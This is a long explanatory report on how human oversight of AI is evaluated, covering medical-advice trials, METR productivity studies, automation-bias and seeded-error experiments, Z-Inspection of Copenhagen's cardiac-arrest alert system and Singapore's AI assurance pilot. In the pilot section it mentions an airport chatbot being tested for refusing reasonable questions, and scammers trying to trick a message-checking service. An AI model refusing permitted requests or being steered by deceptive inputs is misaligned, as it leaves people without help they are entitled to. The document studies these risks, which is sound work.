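According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late (2026)*, the Oxford-led medical-advice trial by Bean and others randomised 1,298 members of the public. The trial found a much larger gap between the models alone (95%) and the people using them (34%), who did no better than the control group.

The models' 95% result depended on a complete description of each case, which a person at home with a headache does not have, so it does not justify telling the public to let the model decide. A test of complementarity should use a baseline that people could actually choose. Here that might be a model that interviews the patient, or a nurse who takes the history and passes it on.

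*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and a complete case. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper proposes testing models directly on this stage by checking whether they ask the key questions first, correct a patient's unsafe plans and leave a usable record for the clinician who takes over.

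But better questions would close only part of the gap, since about half of it arose from how people used the models' answers. Many were given the right condition but chose another, perhaps because the model had listed several possibilities or because they did not believe it.

Developers could look for such failures cheaply by having a second AI play the patient. Simulated patients can reproduce the first part of the gap if they leave out what real patients leave out. To reproduce the second part, they would also have to misread or disregard the advice as often as people do, but a language model playing a patient may well understand the advice too easily. A simulation that stops at the chatbot's last message would miss the second part.

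*SIM-UT (2026)* simulates patients using triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. The simulated patients were based on real conversations from Kenya, South Africa and India, and local teams checked them. Real conversations were still longer and more varied, and the paper recommends monitoring the chatbots after release. Simulated patients seem useful for removing obvious faults before a trial with people, but a good result with them is poor evidence of how that trial will turn out.

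### What people believe about their own work

People can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hurts their work, though asking them is far cheaper than running a trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a trial at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

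Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI (the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed that it had reduced it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning forecast even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The 19% figure is based on the programmers' own reports of how long each task took. Apparently they could report the time they had spent but could not judge how long the same work would have taken without AI. Answering a survey question such as "How much time does AI save you?" requires that second judgement.

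These figures describe tools from early 2025, and programmers have probably gained more from later ones. A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

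Trials of people working with AI may become harder to run as AI improves, because the people who benefit most from it are the least willing to join the control group. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It is also considering a return to assigned tasks, which would stop participants from holding back the tasks they most want to give to an AI.

Surveys remain easy to run, and METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Asked about the value of their work instead, they gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, and METR suspects, without much confidence, that knowing about the earlier trial had made them more careful. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value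 questions. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

### Overseers and inserted errors

An overseer has to notice when the AI is wrong. Automation bias (accepting the machine's output too readily) can lead people into errors they would have avoided unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

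Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the AI system's suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These drops reflect both the loss of helpful advice and the influence of bad advice, and the comparison does not separate the two. The system's error rate was also high, with 12 of 40 suggestions wrong. Radiologists at work might become suspicious of a system that failed so often, or less watchful with one that rarely failed.

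An organisation can test the people who oversee its AI system by planting known errors in the system's outputs, as OpenAI's contractors did with code. In this seeded-error test, the evaluator mixes the altered outputs with correct ones and has people review all of them with the time and software they would have at work.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who could program in Python. An AI agent wrote code for them, and in some tasks the code contained a fault that the supplied automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned all participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed very little.

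Python beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced Python programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The choice of fault mattered even more than Python skill, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An evaluator can therefore change the catch rate greatly by choosing easier or harder errors, so a report that gives the rate should also describe the errors.

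### Hits, false alarms and d′

A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. To measure whether someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones, the evaluator also needs to count how many right outputs they reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, a theory that separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to raise the alarm. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. The measure of ability is

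*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who rejects outputs at random has a *d*′ of 0. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 wrong outputs and rejects 20 of 100 right ones. Then

*d*′ = *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.20) = 0.25 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.1

A second reviewer catches 80 of the wrong outputs but also rejects 40 of the right ones. Her *d*′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), which is again 1.1. She was no better at recognising errors and caught 20 more only because she was more suspicious. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed (2026)* warns that a test rewards suspicion if it scores only hits. The paper recommends including true but surprising statements, so that a reviewer who objects to anything odd loses marks.

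These scores need many examples to be precise. With 100 outputs of each kind, the 95% interval around a score of 1.1 is about ±0.4. With ten of each, it is about ±1.2, which is wide enough to include zero, the score for random guessing. If someone catches every error, the formula gives infinity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

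A reviewer with a *d*′ of 1.1 can make the team less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose the first reviewer, who accepts 80% of right outputs and catches 60% of errors, oversees an AI that is right 90% of the time. If she corrects every error she catches and replaces every right output she rejects with a wrong one, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 78%, which is 12 percentage points below the AI's own.

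She would do better to reject fewer outputs. Right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones, so if accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one, she should reject an output only when what she notices is at least nine times as likely in a wrong output as in a right one. She would then catch about 7% of the errors, reject about 0.5% of the right outputs and raise accuracy from 90% to about 90.2%.

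Missed errors and false alarms rarely do equal harm. If a missed error could kill a patient and a false alarm only means that a colleague takes a second look, the reviewer should object often, and overall accuracy is the wrong measure of her work. Before judging a reviewer, an organisation has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more error.

### Discriminatory recommendations

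Some errors are visible only across many decisions, such as a bias towards hiring men over women when each recommendation may be reasonable on its own. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on human overseers to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers do prevent it. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

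Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that measured whether they paid back money. One group of professionals decided alone. A second group received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. Their screens also showed how many plus or minus signs each applicant received for gender and nationality.

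People were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one, despite the warning and the display. Professionals deciding alone had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

People did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms more than automation bias. Both descriptions seem partly right, because a small influence in the same direction across thousands of choices can change who gets hired even if most people feel they are making up their own minds. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports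 another laboratory study, in which people choosing candidates to interview copied a simulated AI's racial bias more closely.

The Joint Research Centre paid the professionals in its experiment according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They earned nothing extra for being fair, and most would have made more money by following either AI all the time. The experiment therefore shows what people do when correcting discrimination brings them no benefit, as may be the case in many offices, not that they cannot recognise it. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

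### Green's critique of oversight rules

Results like these raise doubts about laws that allow governments to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and official documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having a clerk approve each decision. Others let officials depart from the algorithm's advice. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, in which an official can override the algorithm, understands how it works and does not rely on it too much.

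Green argues that people mostly lack the abilities that all three kinds of rule depend on. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a live facial recognition system about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges did overrule algorithms that assessed the risk of releasing defendants, but often to detain people the algorithms would have released. They were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

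Green's second argument is that oversight rules may lead lawmakers to approve an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, because they believe an overseer will catch its errors. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency can blame the official overseeing it, who had little say in the choice of algorithm. Green thinks that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to publish evidence that their proposed form of oversight works and to win public approval before they start.

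Most of Green's evidence comes from older systems that predict a number or a category, and some of it is more favourable to overseers. He cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The bird-picture example in the 2024 meta-analysis also shows that people can add a lot when they know the subject well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and concludes that the law needs a clearer account of what makes oversight effective. Green's demand for evidence still holds, because mixed results are a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it.

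### Training, interfaces, time and authority

Defenders of human oversight usually argue that overseers fail because organisations prepare and equip them badly. Training is the most common proposal. In the programming study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they began the second round, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. This is encouraging, but everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain some of the rise. Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

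Other evidence on training is mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from language models if they also learn how the models behave. Green cites earlier research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the machine. A general warning did little to help the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, and feedback on real mistakes looks more promising. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

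Interface design can also help, although the most popular idea, having the AI explain itself, has a poor record of exposing errors. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 meta-analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But if an AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to agree with it will produce such a gain, including explanations that make its errors more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Showing people evidence without the AI's verdict worked better for some of the raters at Google DeepMind, and might also suit overseers.

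The programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault, compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This does not prove that slower reviewers find more faults, because repairing a fault also takes time. A better test would give randomly chosen overseers twice as long, though they might not use the extra time. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that the better an AI performs, the more tempted people are to stop checking it, and that a less accurate AI could in some cases lead to better decisions because people stay attentive. An easier way to keep overseers alert might be to insert known errors into their everyday work and tell them afterwards which ones they missed.

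Finally, an overseer needs the **authority** to refuse. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* cites an account in which effective overseers must be able to change the outcome, have access to the relevant facts, control their own behaviour and have the right intentions. None of the experiments varied how much authority people had, so the evidence for its effect is indirect. American judges had full authority and often used it badly. The professionals in Italy and Germany could reject any recommendation, but those interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. A bank that wants its staff to refuse discriminatory advice would probably have to tell them so and not penalise them when refusals slow the work.

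## Expert teams assessing a single use case

A trial can measure how often a bank's staff reject discriminatory advice from an AI system, but it can't determine who is liable when they accept it, or whether loan applicants should know that the system was involved. Answering those questions takes lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers and people who know the work. Z-Inspection is a process in which a team of such people examines one AI system in the setting where it is used. Roberto Zicari and other academics and business professionals developed it in 2019. According to Interoperable Europe's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, an article on a European Commission website, the network behind the process now has more than 100 experts. They are volunteers, and their conclusions are not binding.

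### From set-up to recommendations

In the set-up phase, the organisers ask who requested the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether anyone involved has a conflict of interest. They choose team members by skill. A typical team has a leader, a record-keeper, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts, several specialists in the field and representatives of the system's users. The team then sets the boundaries of the assessment, such as whether to examine only the software or also how staff learn to use it. In slides from 2024, Zicari treats choosing the experts and setting the boundaries as ethical decisions. A team without a nurse, for example, may miss a problem that the ward's nurses know about.

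The assessment phase starts with socio-technical scenarios, which are accounts of who uses the system, what each person wants from it, and what could go wrong. The team also lists what the system's owners claim, the evidence for each claim, and the argument that connects the two. A hospital might claim that a system saves lives and offer its test accuracy as evidence. The connecting argument is that doctors will act on the system's output, but they may not. The team treats a claim without evidence as an assumption and adds it to a list of "issues".

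Experts first describe the issues in their own words. They then map each one to the EU expert group's four ethical principles and seven requirements, so that a cardiologist and a lawyer can see when they have raised the same point. They also look for tensions between values and sort them into three kinds. A true dilemma would arise in any system built for the same task. A dilemma in practice comes from the limits of current technology or resources, and a false dilemma has a solution that serves both values.

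In the resolution phase, the team recommends changes to the system or its use, ways to reduce risks, and ways for people to seek redress. It may also recommend monitoring the system, because new data or working habits can undo an earlier good result.

### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service had been failing to recognise about a quarter of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests during the emergency call. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%, so the service worked with a start-up on an AI system that listens to calls. The system transcribes the speech and estimates from the words whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. If a caller says that someone is unconscious and has blue lips, for instance, the dispatcher sees an on-screen alert and can act on it or ignore it.

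The researchers first ran the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. It recognised 84.1% of the arrests, at a median of 44 seconds into the call, compared with 54 seconds for the dispatchers. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later test of the same model on live calls from September 2018 to the end of 2019. The model remained accurate on these 169,049 calls, which included 1,110 cardiac arrests.

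| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly left alone | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of alarms that were real cardiac arrests | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Fewer than 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest, so most of the model's alarms were false even though it raised no alarm for 97.4% of the other calls.

The trial tested whether the alerts helped dispatchers by randomly showing or withholding them whenever the model suspected a cardiac arrest. After excluding false alarms and other ineligible calls, Blomberg and colleagues compared 654 cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with alerts (296 of 318) and 90.5% without (304 of 336), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

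The alerts may still have helped. The counts give a 95% interval for the difference that runs from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 points, which was the model's advantage over dispatchers in the old recordings. But dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the trial, so even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, the gain could have been at most 9.5 points. If the alerts had led dispatchers to catch half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting the gain.

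The live figures also complicate the claim that the model outperformed the dispatchers. On the *d*′ measure of how well someone tells two things apart, the results are

model: *z*(0.850) − *z*(0.026) ≈ 3.0

dispatchers: *z*(0.775) − *z*(0.004) ≈ 3.4

The measure is rough at such extreme rates, but it suggests that the model caught more arrests because it raised the alarm more readily, not because it was better at recognising them. Raising the alarm more readily may still be the right policy, since missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an ambulance to someone who has fainted. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each additional arrest.

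### What the assessors added

The service put the system into everyday use in autumn 2020, after the trial ended but before its results appeared. A Z-Inspection team of about 30 people started work around the same time. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports ten issues and nine tensions.

The trial did not measure several of the issues. The start-up had trained the model only on Danish calls, and the team heard in a workshop that it missed more arrests when callers spoke another language or a heavy dialect. Dispatchers, some of whom speak English or German, could often handle such calls. Blomberg and colleagues did not report results by language, so the figure for some callers could be much lower than the average of 85.0%. Zicari and colleagues recommended training the model on calls from a more representative population, or warning dispatchers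 when a call differs from the training data. But they give no figures for how many more arrests the model missed on these calls, so a reader can't tell how urgent the problem is.

The team also asked who would be responsible for a death. A dispatcher who ignores a correct alert may have to justify the decision without knowing why the alert appeared. An injured patient might have to prove that the software was defective, although its details are a trade secret. Callers did not know that an AI system was listening. The system lacked the CE marking that shows a product meets European requirements. The team could not establish whether the system legally counted as a medical device and advised the service to ask the authorities.

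Zicari and colleagues noted that the promising results from recordings conflicted with the disappointing trial. They suggested that dispatchers might distrust the system, be tired of false alarms, or not find the alert noticeable enough. These are sensible guesses, but discussion alone could not show which was right. Without the trial, the experts would have had only the recordings, and might reasonably have concluded that the alerts would help.

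Their first recommendation is that the system explain its alerts, for example by showing which words triggered them, because they attribute the trial's outcome partly to a lack of trust. This goes further than the evidence, since the trial did not measure trust. A simpler explanation for much of the result is that dispatchers would have recognised most of these arrests anyway. They missed 22 of the 318 arrests with alerts, and at the control group's rate they would have missed about 30 without them. A second trial could test the recommendation by including explanations with only some alerts. *To explain or not to explain?*, a later analysis of the same system, is more cautious and concludes that the value of explanations depends on the setting, the users, the system's role in the decision, and whether anyone has validated the explanations.

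To avoid conflicts of interest, the team kept the start-up out of the assessment and had no direct contact with it. Its members had not signed a confidentiality agreement, so they could not inspect the model, but they obtained anonymised trial data and reproduced the trial's main findings. Zicari and colleagues call their work a self-assessment by independent experts together with the system's owner. Blomberg, who led the trial and helped to specify the system, is one of the report's authors. His involvement gave the team access to someone who knew the system well, but it also meant that the assessment as a whole was not fully independent.

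The findings also seem to have needed more checking. One passage describes workshops in which dispatchers helped design the alert, while another treats their lack of involvement in designing the system as a problem. Both could be true if the dispatchers helped design only the alert, but the report does not explain this. Zicari and colleagues left the formal verification of claims to a later paper and called their five recommendations preliminary.

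### A checklist that developers can complete themselves

The EU expert group's self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), is a much lighter procedure. The group issued the final list in July 2020. An online version turns an organisation's answers into general recommendations and a score. McCormack and Bendechache report that critics objected that the list has no standard for judging the answers and leaves businesses to assess themselves.

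The developers of the Copenhagen system could have answered ALTAI's questions truthfully by saying that the model had done well on old recordings and that dispatchers were free to ignore it, without anyone having to check whether the alerts helped. Zicari similarly objects that ALTAI does not validate claims or account for changes in a system over time. Members of his initiative also found that many questions did not apply to the systems they assessed. One set is about cyberattacks, for example, but some of the devices had no internet connection.

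A checklist still has practical advantages. A small company can complete it in the first week of a project, when the design is easy to change, and repeat it after each update without recruiting 30 experts. The two methods also work together, and Zicari and colleagues planned to use ALTAI when verifying the Copenhagen claims. It seems sensible for developers to start with the checklist and bring in outsiders where an answer matters and the evidence for it is weak.

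### Later pilots

Public bodies have tried Z-Inspection too. The Dutch province of Friesland developed an AI system that uses satellite images to track two grasses whose spread in nature reserves is a sign of excess nitrogen. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot that combined Z-Inspection with the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a Dutch procedure for government algorithms.

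Interoperable Europe summarises the findings of the three expert groups. The technical group put the system's accuracy at 80%, compared with 65% for maps made by people, but judged it not ready for use. The training data were too limited, and reliable checks on the ground took place only once every 12 years, so nobody could be sure the system would stay that accurate. Ecologists questioned the choice of just two species. The ethics group noted that farmers could face stricter rules because of the maps, even though the system makes no decisions about them. An accuracy test would not have revealed either of these last two concerns. The article lists the system as in development but does not connect this to the assessment.

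In the newest case, from South Korea, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) assessed XPRS, a tool that shows doctors and patients which genes contribute most to a person's estimated genetic risk of type 2 diabetes. Their paper, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, concluded that the tool was not ready for clinical use. Its developers used Korean and Japanese data, so it may work less well for other populations, and the genetic score leaves out lifestyle. The team also called for accuracy and reliability thresholds but did not specify them.

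In this case the team also tried HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing risks to human rights. An AI system drafted answers to HUDERIA's questions, and the experts reviewed them. Many answers were too general, but some raised points that the experts had missed in months of discussion, which is a good reason to combine open discussion with a structured list.

### Repeatability, results and cost

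None of these publications compares two independent teams' assessments of the same system, but indirect evidence suggests that their findings would differ. More than 40 experts assessing a system that scores lung damage in COVID-19 patients raised over 50 issues, and different working groups assigned similar issues to very different EU requirements. The initiative's members have since found that mapping issues to the seven requirements works best, because the four principles are too broad and the sub-requirements offer too many choices. Interoperable Europe acknowledges that results may depend on who is in the team.

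Comparing two teams' assessments would not be hard. Suppose one team lists 10 issues and a second team, working separately from the same documents, lists 12, with six in common. The second team found 60% of the first team's issues. If it also found 60% of all the issues, the total would be 12 / 0.6 = 20, and the two teams together would have found 16 and missed four. Both teams are more likely to find the obvious issues, so the true number missed would probably be higher. A hospital could still judge the value of an assessment better from a rough estimate of the issues missed than from the number listed.

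There is a little evidence that assessments change systems. The initiative reports that when its members helped design a tool for classifying skin lesions, a disagreement between medical experts led the developers to refine the tool's main goal. Beuthan and colleagues plan to study whether XPRS's explanations improve users' understanding and decisions, but they credit reviewers' feedback for the plan. Zicari and colleagues do not report that the Copenhagen service adopted any of the recommendations, and they acknowledge that they cannot make an organisation follow their advice. Change seems more likely when a team arrives early, because nobody has yet bought the system or trained staff to use it. No study has compared assessed systems with similar unassessed ones to test whether assessment leads to changes.

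The effort required is just as uncertain. The Copenhagen assessment lasted about seven months, but Zicari and colleagues do not report how many hours it took. If each of the 30 members had given 20 hours, the total would have been 600 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. Using volunteers makes the process look cheap but limits what it can do, and past teams have lacked the time and expertise for code reviews or red teaming. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 projects in Dutch government organisations, which were mostly positive about FRAIA but found it time-consuming, according to a summary by PONT Data&Privacy, a Dutch publisher. A ministry with hundreds of algorithms could not give each one to a large team. The Z-Inspection initiative is now working on a faster version of its process and on guidance about when the full process is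 worthwhile.

Defenders of Z-Inspection would say that much of this criticism misunderstands its purpose, which is to bring tensions into the open for debate, not to produce a score. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) identifies the method's strength as its "resistance to simplifications" and recommends such assessments as preparation for the more administrative work of complying with the law. On this view, it is no failure if two teams emphasise different things, because a lawyer and a nurse should notice different problems. A single score for Copenhagen would also have hidden the trade-off between catching more cardiac arrests and sending fewer ambulances to false alarms.

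This is a good reply when the disagreement is about values. Two reasonable teams could differ on whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. But assessments also contain factual claims, such as that the system misses more cardiac arrests among callers who don't speak Danish, or that explanations would make dispatchers act on more alerts. Two teams should not reach opposite conclusions about those claims, and when they do, someone needs to measure what actually happens.

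## Outside testing of deployed applications

Expert teams like the one in Copenhagen can spot a doubtful claim, but they often lack the time, software and test data to check it. Specialist firms sell this kind of testing. In February 2025, Singapore's media regulator and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to learn how such firms test products in real use. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed a generative AI application with 16 testing firms. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open only to selected users, and one was still in testing. The testers had to come from outside the organisation responsible for the application and test the application itself, not just the underlying model or the company's procedures.

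Each pair chose which risks to test, how to measure them, what to feed the application, and who or what would score the output.

### Risks and metrics

The deployers named the risks that worried them, and the pairs tested as many as the timetable allowed. They most often tested for inaccurate or incomplete output, in 15 of the 17 cases. Nine cases covered breaches of rules specific to the use, such as investment advice rules for a bank's email writer. Nine covered harmful or offensive content, and five unfair bias. Some risks were too specific to appear on a general list of AI risks. For example, CheckMate, which runs a service for checking suspicious messages, feared that scammers would trick the service into declaring their own messages genuine.

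Choosing a metric often meant deciding what counted as a failure. Changi Airport worried that its visitor chatbot would turn away reasonable questions, so its metric was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered. For a tool that screens job candidates, the testers used the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

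Standard metrics can hide such decisions. "Faithfulness", a common score for summaries, can mean that the source supports every statement, or only that it contradicts none of them. Suppose a summary says that a patient has no family history of cancer, but the source never mentions family history. The summary fails under the first definition and passes under the second. AI Verify Foundation advises having a subject expert approve the exact definition, which seems wise because the metric's name doesn't show which one is being used.

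### Test data and evaluators

Thirteen of the 17 pairs struggled to find or generate relevant test data, so many made their own. Ten cases used simulated inputs, nine used application-specific data, seven used red teaming and five used public benchmarks. For the airport chatbot, the testing firm Guardrails AI invented visitor types and had a language model write large numbers of questions for them. Another firm, Resaro, introduced missing values and wrong numbers into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant. Verify AI had a language model write questions from the same document that a road-safety chatbot used for its answers. This method is quick, but the questions probably share the document's vocabulary, which drivers may not use.

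All of these methods feed inputs to an application and score the outputs. They don't test the staff who are supposed to check those outputs, although 12 of the 17 applications had a human in the loop. If a bank learned that 3% of its drafted emails were wrong, it would still not know how many of those its managers would send. Monitoring when staff overrule an application, which AI Verify Foundation also recommends, would give some idea of how well they catch errors, but it would not reveal the errors they accept.

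Most testers used a few hundred test cases, while two used tens or even hundreds of thousands. The number needed depends on how rare the failure is. In an essay for the pilot's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts per kind of risk. That is far too few. The chance of seeing such a failure at least once in 10,000 independent prompts is

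1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.63

To be 95% confident of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, a tester needs about 30,000 prompts, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. A few hundred cases can expose common faults but will usually miss one this rare.

Most pairs used both people and AI judges to score the results, often with people checking the AI judge's scores. The report's text gives 14 cases with an AI judge and 13 with human review, but its table gives 13 and 14. The text also counts ten cases with rule-based logic, while the table counts nine. These differences don't change the general picture, but none of the figures can be treated as exact.

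### Looking inside the hospital's application

SoftServe, the consultancy that tested Changi General Hospital's application, compared its follow-up recommendations with a specialist's and also checked the steps in between. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), SoftServe compared each of the eight extracted facts with the specialists' version. It also wrote the American guideline as a decision tree in ordinary code, which could work out what recommendation should follow from a given set of facts.

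A simplified, invented guideline shows why this helps. Suppose patients should return in three years if they had at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more, and otherwise in seven years. One patient had six polyps, the largest 12 mm. The application counts only two but still recommends three years because of the large polyp. Another patient also had six polyps, none larger than 6 mm. The application again counts two and recommends seven years, so the patient returns four years late.

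Comparing the facts, the decision tree's answer and the specialist's answer helps to locate the fault:

| Extracted facts | Recommendation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Differs from the decision tree's | The application misapplied the guideline |
| Wrong | Follows from those facts, but differs from the specialist's | The application misread the report |
| Wrong | Matches the specialist's | The application misread the report but the error did not affect the advice |
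| Right | Matches the decision tree's, but not the specialist's | The code omits a case, or the specialist's label is wrong |

SoftServe found that the code omitted some unusual cases. It also checked the application's facts for contradictions, such as a size for the largest adenoma (a type of polyp) when the count of adenomas was zero. It planned to check the specialists' labels the same way but did not do so during the pilot.

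An average score can hide a decisive error. If the score is the share of the eight facts that a summary gets right, a summary with the wrong number of polyps still scores 87.5%. If ten summaries in 100 contain that error and the others are perfect, the average is

0.90 × 100% + 0.10 × 87.5% = 98.75%

An application that got a harmless detail wrong in ten summaries would have the same average. The hospital could avoid this by reporting accuracy separately for each fact and failing any summary that gets a decisive fact wrong.

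SoftServe did not test quite the same version that clinicians would use, because the hospital slightly changed the application's instructions so that software could read the eight facts. The sample of about 100 reports also leaves a wide margin of error. If the application had made the right recommendation for 95 of 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 89% to 98%. With 950 right out of 1,000, it would run from about 93% to 96%.

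Access to the intermediate steps can also make attacks more effective. The testing firm Advai refined its attacks using its knowledge of how CheckMate's service passes work from one step to the next. But four pairs in the pilot reported lacking detailed records of what happened inside the application. Without those records, a tester may have no way to find out why an answer is wrong.

### What the pilot could not measure

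The organisers did not ask to see test results, which remained confidential to each deployer and tester. This probably made companies more willing to take part, especially those with products already in use. It also means the pilot documents how firms test, but not how many faults they found or missed, or how many the deployers fixed.

Much of the advice in the pilot's report comes from firms that sell testing. They have useful experience, but also an interest in persuading readers that testing is difficult and worth paying for. PwC, for example, recommended combining AI judges with human checks, and it sells tools that use AI judges. It said it had not observed bias when a judge came from the same model family as the application, but gave no data. OpenAI's results with its GDPval grader are a reason to check for such bias directly.

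The pilot also could not establish whether two firms would reach the same verdict on one product. Two applications had more than one testing firm, but the firms did different work. At Changi Airport, for example, PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary visitors. Participants wanted common standards so that two testers would get the same result from the same system.

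### From pilot to standing programme

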